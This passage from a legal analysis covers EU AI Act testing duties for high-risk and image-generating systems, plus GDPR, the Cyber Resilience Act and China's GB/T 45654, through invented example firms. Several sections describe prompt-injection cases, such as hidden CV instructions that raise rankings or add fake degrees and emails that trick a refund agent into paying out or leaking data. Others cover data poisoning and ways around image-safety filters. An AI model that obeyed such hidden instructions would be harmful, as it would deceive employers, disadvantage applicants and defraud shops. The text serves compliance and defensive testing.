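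Substantially modifying a high-risk system has the same effect, if the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The agency might make such a change by retraining the tool on its own past hiring decisions. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

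A company also becomes the provider if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a shop that bought the refund assistant might tell it to rank applicants for temporary jobs. The shop would then be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. This is probably the easiest way to become a provider by accident, since redirecting an agent may require only a few sentences of new instructions and no training compute. The Commission's one-third compute threshold for modified general-purpose models doesn't change this, because it concerns who is the provider of a model, not of a system.

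### Objections to classifying by purpose

Companies have a strong interest in a clear line between high-risk and other uses. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that classification determines the cost of deploying a system and sometimes whether a company can use it at all. Another law firm, William Fry, says in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that industry had been asking for this kind of guidance.

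But a company with a versatile product can object to the guidance on broad marketing. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, whereas the draft guidelines allow a purpose to be inferred from what the provider fails to exclude. A court might find that this goes beyond the Act. It would also burden small companies, which would have to go through Annex III and exclude each use in all their documents. The Commission has a good reason for its reading, though. If silence kept a product outside the high-risk class, providers could avoid that class by building versatile products and not stating their purpose.

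Companies can also object that the list ignores scale. A tool that ranks five applicants for a Saturday job in a bakery is in the same class as one that filters a million applications a year. The Article 6(3) exception does not cover the bakery's tool, because ranking people is profiling regardless of how many are ranked.

In 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, European Digital Rights and more than 100 other civil-society organisations asked legislators to remove the exception because it would let developers decide whether the rules applied to them. The final Act's safeguards against this, including the public register and the fines, work best against a provider that claims the exception openly. A provider that decides its product isn't on the list does not have to register anything, so an authority may not learn of the decision until someone complains.

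A related objection is that harm depends on what a system does, whatever its provider intended. Defenders of the Act can reply that nobody knows a product's actual uses before it is sold, and that Article 25 makes a customer responsible if it changes the purpose. This reply is reasonable for ordinary use but doesn't cover attacks. If a hidden instruction in a CV made the exempt reformatting tool add a degree the applicant never earned, it could mislead the employer as badly as a false ranking would.

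## What high-risk status requires in testing

The provider of a high-risk AI system must test it before selling it, against targets set in advance, and keep the results. The AI Act does not explicitly require this provider to do adversarial testing. But where a system's security depends on how a model reacts to an attacker, the provider can hardly meet Articles 9 and 15 without it. The recruiter's tool is such a system, and its provider's obligations begin on 2 December 2027. The shop assistant is not high-risk, so these rules don't bind its maker unless the maker adds the credit feature.

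### Article 9: testing as part of risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process the provider repeats for as long as the product is on the market. The provider must identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

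Misuse can be deliberate, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the Act, clarifies in a note to the Act's definition of misuse. For example, a recruiter should probably foresee that a hiring manager might type an instruction into the job description telling the recruiter's tool to rank women lower. An applicant who hides text in a CV is less clearly misusing the tool, because the employer is the one using it. But Article 9 also covers known and foreseeable risks in ordinary use, and doctored CVs are now a known risk.

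Under Article 9(6), testing helps the provider choose suitable risk-management measures and must ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9(8) requires tests before the system goes on the market, and earlier in development where appropriate. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

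A metric is what the provider measures, and a probabilistic threshold is how often the system may fail. The Act gives no figure for the threshold. The recruiter could measure the share of CVs with a hidden instruction that reach the top five when the same CVs without it do not. It would write down the highest share it is willing to accept before running the test, because a firm that first saw a result of 12% might persuade itself that 15% was acceptable.

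### Article 15: accidents and attacks

Article 15(4) deals with accidents, requiring a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment. At the recruiter, a scanned CV might lack a page, or the software might read two columns as one. The paragraph also covers systems that continue to learn after release. If the recruiter retrained its model on customers' hiring decisions that the tool's own rankings had influenced, the model would be learning from its earlier mistakes as if they were correct.

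Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidential information, and exploitation of flaws in the model.

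An applicant who hides text in a CV fits this description, because applicants are authorised to send in a CV but not to choose where it ranks. A customer's employee is a harder case because they have permission to use the tool. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read Article 15 broadly, as covering anyone who deliberately tries to get round a system's safeguards, including users. Even on a narrower reading, Article 9 would cover the employee's behaviour as foreseeable misuse.

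Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the list of attacks for concentrating on tampering with data, models or inputs, when an attacker might instead lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. This omission would matter to the shop-assistant maker if it added credit decisions. The list suits the recruiter's tool rather well, because the tool takes in a CV and produces a ranking.

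### Whether this is a duty of adversarial testing

The argument against such a duty comes from the Act's wording. Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to conduct and document adversarial testing, while Article 15 asks for resilience and suitable "technical solutions". Lawyers usually assume that when a legislator uses a term in one article and omits it from another, the difference is intentional. The annexes differ in the same way. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which catalogues the Act's security duties, lists measures against attacks under Article 15(5) and adversarial testing under Annex XI, the documentation list for general-purpose models.

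The drafting history weakens this argument. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required resilience to third parties, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. They may have written "adversarial testing" into those rules without deciding anything about the earlier ones.

Article 9(6) is the best evidence for a duty to do adversarial testing. It requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including resilience to attack. A provider that tests only accuracy has therefore done only part of what Article 9 requires. Article 13 supports this reading because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system, which a provider could not truthfully do without running security tests.

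As with the shop assistant's €20 limit, an ordinary software test is sometimes enough. If the recruiter converts every CV into an image and passes on only the text a person would see, such a test can confirm that white text on a white background no longer reaches the model. But the conversion doesn't stop an instruction in small visible type, or an applicant who rewords a CV until it ranks higher. Nobody can predict from a model's weights how it will treat such CVs, so someone has to write some and run them through the model.

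The Act is therefore best read as requiring providers of high-risk systems to test resilience to attack while leaving the method open. Unlike providers of the largest models, who must do adversarial testing, they may argue that other evidence is enough, although that argument would be hard to win for a language model that ranks people.

Scholars tend to agree, though some go further than others. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) finds that Article 15(5) explicitly demands protection from adversarial attacks, which is a demand for a result. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) likewise conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act demands resilience to disruptions of performance. Teichmann goes further in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. He argues that providers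 must anticipate known forms of attack, and he gives adversarial penetration testing as an example of the current best practice that the Act expects them to take into account.

The most direct support comes from *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which matches each of the Act's requirements with ways to verify it. The only method it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming. Buscemi and colleagues do not intend the list to be prescriptive or exhaustive, so it shows what two research institutes consider normal practice rather than what the law requires.

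Authorities and courts will have no cases to decide until the obligations apply, so there are only indirect signs of the official view. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The draft standard that the Commission requested for Article 15(5) includes adversarial testing. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which may settle in practice what testing is required.

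### The draft standards

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the Act, argues that a law written for every kind of AI system needs detailed standards to complement it. Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that follow one cited in the Official Journal are legally presumed to comply. The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, and the one for Article 9 is prEN 18228, on risk management.

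Clause 11 of prEN 18282 covers testing in about four pages. One part concerns "life cycle triggers", meaning events that call for tests. A new round of fine-tuning or a change of base model would be obvious candidates. Besides poisoning and confidentiality tests, the clause has a heading for tests that look for exploitable weaknesses in the model or algorithm.

The part on adversarial testing has four headings: general requirements, the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of the test, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can greatly change the result, because a tester who has the model's weights will usually find more than one who can only submit CVs. The recruiter's attackers are somewhere in between. Anyone can download the open model and practise on it in private as often as they like, but only the recruiter has the fine-tuned version. A trick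 that works on the open model may well work on the fine-tuned one, so the recruiter should let its testers practise on the open model too.

Clause 11 ends with "composite and red-team testing" and acceptance criteria. A composite test presumably combines several attacks. For example, a tester might plant a phrase in the recruiter's fine-tuning data and later submit a CV that contains it. Either step could look harmless if tested alone.

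The free public sample of the draft contains only the headings of clause 11, so it doesn't show which tests are compulsory, which events trigger them or what result counts as acceptable. According to the scope clause, the standard supplies objective criteria for judging whether a measure works, but a firm must obtain the full draft to read them.

The sample shows that CEN-CENELEC had language models in mind. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which the Act mentions by name. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system retrieves while it works, and its definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting the developer's standing instructions. However, the part on measures for generative models is only about a page long.

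According to the introduction, no system can be secure against every attack. The draft allows justified alternatives where a technique is not reasonably attainable, which will probably matter most to small firms. A firm of 12 people could plausibly explain that it could not afford an outside red team, so two employees had attacked the tool with the help of an automated program. It would have no plausible excuse for skipping testing altogether, because hiding a test sentence in a CV takes a minute.

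Findings under the cybersecurity draft go into the risk management process described in prEN 18228 rather than a separate one. prEN 18228 applies to providers of any size and has its own clause on testing, with headings for the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. It requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so the recruiter may follow it fully and still have to choose and defend its own threshold.

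CEN-CENELEC sent both drafts to its national members for comment in May 2026. Neither creates a presumption of compliance until the committee has dealt with the comments, the members have approved a final text and the Commission has had it cited in the Official Journal. Until then, the drafts are a useful guide to what experts expect. A provider can also demonstrate compliance by other means, and in some cases compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, will satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

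### The new dates and the systems already on sale

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can go on selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

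The recruiter could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and remain exempt for years, though in practice the exemption may end sooner. The recital's wording about units and models suits a machine better than online software that changes every month, and the amendment does not define a significant change. Moving to a new base model would probably be one, while correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Retraining is less clear. The rule could also discourage a firm from repairing a weakness, although a narrow security fix would probably not change the design significantly. If the recruiter sells to town councils, it has to prepare for 2030 anyway.

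### Whether the delay was justified

According to the amendment's recitals, legislators delayed the date because the standards, many of the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance were late. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would make compliance much more expensive without sufficient justification.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the effect on fundamental rights at a time when AI was changing quickly, and asked legislators to keep any delay as short as possible. The exemption for existing systems strengthens this criticism. An applicant ranked by a tool that was already on sale and never changes significantly may never receive the protection that others will receive 16 months late.

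The lack of standards is a good reason to delay some duties but not others. Without standards, a small firm cannot know what test result an authority will accept, and it might pay for one set of tests now and another when the standard appears. But a firm can already test whether a hidden sentence moves a weak CV to the top of the list. Legislators could have required basic tests and records from August 2026 and left the detailed criteria for later.

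The Commission originally proposed that the obligations start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final regulation fixes those dates, which makes planning easier for companies, but the obligations will start even if the standards are late again.

### What small firms are spared

Most of the help for small firms concerns paperwork. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing before, during and after development. Small and medium-sized firms may simplify some parts of this system, and the Commission has to explain which. Only firms without partner or linked enterprises qualify, so the recruiter might lose this option if a larger company bought a quarter of its shares. Small firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, once the Commission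 has produced it.

Article 17(2) makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, but every provider must still meet the degree of rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. Under Article 63, the simplified system does not exempt anyone from Articles 9 and 15. The recruiter, with only 12 employees, may therefore write a three-page test procedure where a bank would write fifty, but its size does not allow it to accept a tool that is easier to manipulate.

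A small firm can also seek help from a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, four months before the recruiter's obligations start. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must publish a template for monitoring a system after release, which the recruiter could use to plan its repeat tests.

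Breaching the high-risk requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The July amendment extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. If the recruiter had a turnover of €1.5 million, it would risk a fine of at most €45,000 for a breach, and at most €15,000 (1% of turnover) for giving an authority misleading information. An order to withdraw its only product from the market would probably do it more harm.

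### The recruiter's tests and records

The recruiter assesses its own tool's compliance and signs a declaration before the tool goes on sale, because only biometric systems, among the uses in Annex III, may need an outside assessor. With no assessor to point out missing tests, the recruiter has to find the gaps itself. After the sale, it answers to a national market surveillance authority. The AI Office would take over supervision only if the same company, or group of companies, had developed both the model and the system.

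A provider of a hiring system could begin by testing each stage of its software. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for such providers. They divide a hiring system into extracting information from the CV, converting it into numerical form, scoring it against the job, drawing up a shortlist and the final human decision. Hidden text enters during extraction, while flattering rewording affects the scoring. Testing only the final shortlist might detect both without showing where to fix either.

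The list in Article 15(5) then helps the recruiter check that it has not forgotten a type of attack.

| Attack in Article 15(5) | How it could affect the recruiter's tool | Evidence the recruiter could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds doctored CVs to the fine-tuning examples | The origin of each batch, and tests with suspicious phrases |
| Model poisoning | The firm downloads a tampered copy of the open model | The download source, a file check and tests of the base model |
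| Inputs that make the model err | An applicant hides instructions or rewords a CV | Rankings of the same CVs before and after tampering |
| Confidentiality attacks | A user gets the tool to reveal details from another person's CV | Attempts to extract CVs used in fine-tuning |
| Model flaws | The model reacts strongly to an irrelevant detail, and applicants find out | Results of open-ended red teaming, with the fixes |

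The recruiter may decide that one of these attacks is not relevant, since the Act requires measures only "where appropriate". For instance, a tool that outputs only a list of applicant numbers is unlikely to reveal anyone's personal details. The recruiter should record that reasoning.

Annex IV sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The recruiter must describe its testing procedures, its test data, its cybersecurity measures and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements. It must also include its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If the tool failed in March and passed in May after a repair, both reports belong in the file. An authority may well find that history more convincing than a single perfect score. The simplified form may shorten the descriptions, but the recruiter has to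 keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

The recruiter knows least about the open model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company that builds a high-risk system is responsible for it, even when that company depends on a model developer for the technical information it needs. In their example, a company uses another company's model without fine-tuning it. The recruiter has the advantage of holding the weights, so it can attack the model as often as it likes without permission. But its fine-tuning may have weakened safeguards that the original developer tested, so any test results published with the open model are for a different product from the one the recruiter sells.

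## Rules that apply whatever the model's size

Under the rules discussed so far, the shop-assistant maker has no statutory duty to test anything. It rents its model and has trained nothing, and paying refunds is not a high-risk use. But its assistant reads customers' names, addresses and complaints, so it is covered by the EU's data protection law, which calls for regular security testing. Several other laws also apply regardless of model size, though some mention adversarial testing more directly than others.

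| Rule | Who must follow it | Testing under attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Implied; a recital mentions red teaming |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Partly named: questions about risky content, but no attacks on safeguards |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | Testing named, attacks implied |
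| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected software and devices | Testing named, attacks implied |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Named |
| US law on connected medical devices | Manufacturers | Absent from the statute, named in official guidance |

### The EU ban on abusive imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Products already on sale get no extra time to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, introduced the ban. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

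The part of the ban that protects adults covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to tools that produce only text. It also excludes cartoons, pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and images of people nobody could identify. The part on child abuse material takes its definitions from a 2011 directive, which deals with visual material and live performances.

Neither invented company generates images, but the shop-assistant maker would if it added a virtual fitting room for clothes shops. A customer would upload a photo, and a rented image model would show the person in it wearing a coat from the catalogue. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation mentions try-on applications as lawful if they expose no intimate parts, or do so only with the person's explicit consent. But a customer could upload a photo of a colleague and ask to see them in transparent clothing without their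 consent.

An app sold for undressing people in photos is banned because of its intended purpose. Under Article 5(1a)(a)(ii), a system with an innocent purpose is also banned if it can easily produce the forbidden material and lacks adequate safeguards. Unlike the high-risk classification, which depends on the use a provider describes, this rule depends on what the system can do, so the maker of the fitting room cannot avoid it by writing "for coats only" in the instructions.

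The first test under the rule is whether the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. After the Grok affair, few makers of image tools could call such misuse unforeseeable, though it is more likely when customers can type anything than when they choose from a fixed menu. Reproducibility is a question of fact. An explicit image that appears once in 10,000 requests and that nobody can get again is hardly reproducible, while one that a certain wording produces one time in five clearly is. The Act gives no figure, and a provider can only tell the two cases apart by sending the same request many times.

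The output must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification", a phrase the amended Act does not define. Retraining the model on explicit images is surely a significant modification, unlike rewording a request or changing a setting. Open-source releases are harder to judge. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022, could switch off its safety filter by changing a few lines of code. A provider might call that a modification of its product, but an authority might answer that it is not significant because anyone can copy the change from a web forum in a minute.

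A system that meets both conditions is still lawful if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Recital 12's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. Article 5 itself uses stricter wording, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Together, the two texts probably mean that a provider does not break the law merely because one determined tester once got past the safeguards.

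The safeguards must also include correcting misuse that the provider observes or that somebody reports. A provider could therefore pass every test at launch and breach the ban later by ignoring a complaint. The maker of the fitting room runs it on its own servers, so it can block the account, repair the safeguard and repeat the reported request with variations to check that the repair works. A developer that published its system for download cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, but under Recital 12 its corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how it distributes the system.

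The Act does not require providers to attack their own products, but a provider that has never tried to defeat its filter has little evidence to offer an authority that asks whether the filter "demonstrably" works against people who try to get round it. User complaints would show only the failures that someone noticed and reported, after the harm. The supplier's test results for the rented image model would help, but the maker has added an upload button, its own instructions and perhaps its own filter, and the standard for measures in recital 12 is what is reasonable for the specific system.

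A safer design can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the fitting room only pasted a flat picture of the coat over the photo and generated nothing underneath, it could not undress anyone, and an ordinary software test could confirm this. Few shops would want something so crude, but they might accept a version that limits customers to a catalogue without underwear and discards any output in which a filter detects nudity. The maker would still have to run adversarial tests on the filter and the photo upload, but there would be no free text box to test.

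Deployers are liable under the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. A shop that uses a virtual fitting room to sell coats therefore does not breach the ban, even if the maker's safeguards are poor.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that fines for breaching Article 5 are the highest in the AI Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a maker with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. This lower maximum does not apply to small mid-caps that breach Article 5.

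National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework, The Brussels Times reports. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services, so an app store might contact a small developer before an authority does.

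Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Providers of image generators must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. On the same day, the extra time to comply ran out for systems on sale before August 2026. That extra time never covered the other transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the marking to be robust as far as is technically feasible. To test this, the maker of the fitting room would have to crop, compress and re-save some of its images and check whether software can still detect the mark.

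### When a successful test would be a crime

Testers can check the safeguards for adults without harming anyone by using photos of colleagues who have given explicit consent, or computer-generated faces of people who don't exist. Generated faces are enough to test a filter that blocks all nudity. They are less useful if the safeguard depends on who is in the picture, such as one meant to recognise that a customer has uploaded someone else's photo. Testing that kind of safeguard requires real people who have agreed to it.

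Testing for child sexual abuse material is much harder, because a tester who gets through the safeguards produces an illegal image and may have committed an offence. Making or possessing such material is a crime across the EU, and under the 2011 directive this can include realistic images of children who do not exist.

Article 5(1)(bb) makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive, which requires countries to punish these acts when someone commits them without right, so countries can exempt people such as police investigators. Recital 13 gives red teaming to check compliance with the ban as another example of legitimate use. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a defence that a country's criminal code lacks, so a tester has to find the defence in national law before starting.

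In November 2025 the government of the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this purpose. Authorisation gives testers more certainty than a defence, which may only help after an investigation has begun. Such a scheme suits large developers and specialist charities better than a 12-person firm, which is unlikely to have staff who could do the work safely.

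A small provider can still collect considerable indirect evidence. It can test whether the system produces any sexual content, using fictional adults. If the system never does, it is unlikely to produce sexual content involving children. The provider can also test the filter on incoming requests with the image generator disconnected, so that no image can result. Even then it should take legal advice first, because writing the requests may itself raise legal questions in some countries. These tests do not prove that the safeguards would stop someone determined to abuse the complete system. For that evidence, the provider may have to rely on an authorised organisation or on tests by the developer of the rented model.

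### China's standard for generative AI services

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), specifies how many test questions a provider should have and how many answers must be acceptable. It took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

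The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the standard is not binding on its own. But China's rules on generative AI require a company to file a public service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for those services and supports their filing and registration. A company that builds on a model somebody else has already filed generally registers its application instead. A provider that wants approval would therefore be unwise to ignore the standard, though CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

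The central requirement, in clause 5.2, is that at least 90% of the model's sampled answers be free of 31 listed risks. These include risks familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Appendix B describes how to measure the rate and adds two tests of refusals.

| Questions in the test bank | Minimum number | Sample for the test | Result needed |
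|---|---|---|---|
| On the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the 90% figure is in the main text. The required number of questions and the refusal rates are in Appendix B, which the original marks as informative, so a provider could in principle measure its model another way. The appendix also recommends at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider needs another 870 of its own choosing to reach 2,000. The provider should update the question bank at least once a month.

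It is sensible to pair the two refusal tests, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. A provider's model must pass both, with at most 15 mistakes in each sample of 300.

China's 90% pass rate applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a provider can't reach it by adding a filter that removes bad answers. The EU's ban on abusive imagery instead applies to the complete system, including its safeguards. A weak model behind a good filter might therefore satisfy the EU rule but fail the Chinese test. A model that passes the Chinese test could still be part of an application that fails badly.

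It is debatable whether this amounts to adversarial testing. Among other training measures, the standard suggests a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which is close to what a red team would write. But the provider may use that bank to improve the model and then retest it, and a model can learn to handle those questions without becoming safer on others. Monthly updates only partly solve this. The test also does not require testers to change approach after a refusal, as a real attacker would.

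The standard addresses attacks mainly through monitoring. Clause 5.3 requires providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. An assessor checks this by reading the provider's monitoring documents and logs, without trying an attack. Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has planted) and have a procedure for repeating their safety assessments after important updates.

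The recruiter would probably be outside the standard even if it sold its tool in China, because its customers are employers and the standard covers services to the public. The shop assistant writes to the public, but as a refund agent it has little power to shape opinion. If its maker ran the tests anyway, they would miss its main weakness, which is that a hidden instruction can make it pay an undeserved refund. The answer sent with that refund can be polite and contain none of the 31 risks.

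### Personal data: Article 32 of the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security that is appropriate to the risk. Paragraph 1(d) lists one such measure as "a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of the security. The article has applied since 2018, to a 12-person firm as much as to a large AI developer.

The article binds both the company that decides why to use the data (the controller) and any company that handles the data on its behalf (the processor). With the shop assistant, the shop is normally the controller and the maker is its processor. The recruiter is a processor when it ranks applicants for an employer, but it is probably the controller of the CVs it collected for its own fine-tuning.

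Article 32 covers risks such as unauthorised disclosure, and many of these come from people who try to cause them. If a customer's email can contain a hidden request for other customers' order details, testing with only honest emails reveals little about whether the assistant would comply. However, the article does not mention attacks, and it introduces its list of measures with "as appropriate", so an organisation could argue that it does not need a particular test. The organisation may also take cost and the state of the art into account.

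The GDPR duty covers only some of the ways the assistant can fail. An email that tricks it into paying an undeserved refund costs the shop money but may not expose personal data. A maker that tested only for GDPR compliance could therefore check thoroughly for data leaks without testing for refund fraud.

Some developers regard an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous, which would put the model itself outside the GDPR. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted an opinion saying that authorities should check this case by case. It said the evidence should include tests of how well the model resists known attacks, such as attempts to extract its training data or to find out whether a certain person's data was in it. If the recruiter wants to call its fine-tuned model anonymous, it should therefore first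 try to extract the CVs from it.

Regulators treat poor testing as a security failure. In October 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner, who applies a nearly identical article, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after criminals stole the data of more than six million people. The Commissioner criticised Capita for, among other things, running penetration tests on some important systems only when it first set them up. The case involved a conventional attack on a large company's network, so it does not show how an authority would treat an untested AI assistant, but it suggests that a single test before launch is not "regular" testing. If a supplier updates the rented model behind an assistant every few months, the assistant probably needs a new test after each update.

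Missing records also became harder to defend in 2023, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. Dated test results are an obvious way to do so. The court also ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. Fines for breaching Article 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR sets no lower maximum for small firms, though any fine must be proportionate.

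### Connected products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices that can connect to a network or another device. It has no compute threshold and applies to small manufacturers too. Whether it covers an AI application depends largely on how the customer receives the application.

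The Act covers programs that customers install, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the program needs to do its job. It normally does not cover services that customers use only through a website, so it would not cover the recruiter's tool if employers uploaded CVs to the recruiter's website. But an 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on an employer's own server, and some employers may prefer that to sending CVs elsewhere. If the recruiter sold them an installable version, it would become a manufacturer under the Act. So would the shop-assistant maker if it supplied its agent as an app for the shop's computers.

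The rented model behind that app is probably not part of the product, because the European Union counts remote processing only if the manufacturer developed it or had it developed. The app's maker would still have to consider what the model could do with the access the app gives it. Another EU security law, NIS 2, may apply to cloud services outside the Act, but generally only to companies of at least medium size.

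The developer of the recruiter's open model may have no duties under the Act, because publishing free software without earning money from it does not count as a commercial activity. The recruiter's own duties extend to the parts it did not write, because manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build in components from others, including open-source ones.

Annex I contains the main requirements. A product must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market, to the extent that the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. The second part of the annex requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security, so a manufacturer cannot comply by never looking for vulnerabilities. The technical documentation must include the test reports.

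The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is wide enough to include susceptibility to hidden instructions, though the Act does not address this explicitly. Industry practice supports this reading. In 2025 Microsoft assigned an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities to EchoLeak, a flaw through which a specially written email could have made its Copilot assistant leak a user's data.

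David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. If every remaining weakness counted under this reading, nobody could lawfully sell an email-reading agent as installable software. But the Act defines a weakness as "exploitable" only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. A manufacturer could argue that a limit on refunds and a human check on unusual ones leave an attacker with little to gain, but it would need tests of the complete product to support that argument.

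Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start applying to the recruiter. The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products sold before then. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the shop-assistant maker supplied its agent as an app and found that a customer had used hidden text to obtain refunds, it could have only 24 hours to send the early warning.

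Manufacturers do not have to file these reports for weaknesses they find through their own good-faith testing. Breaching the Act's main requirements or its reporting duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the duty still applies to them.

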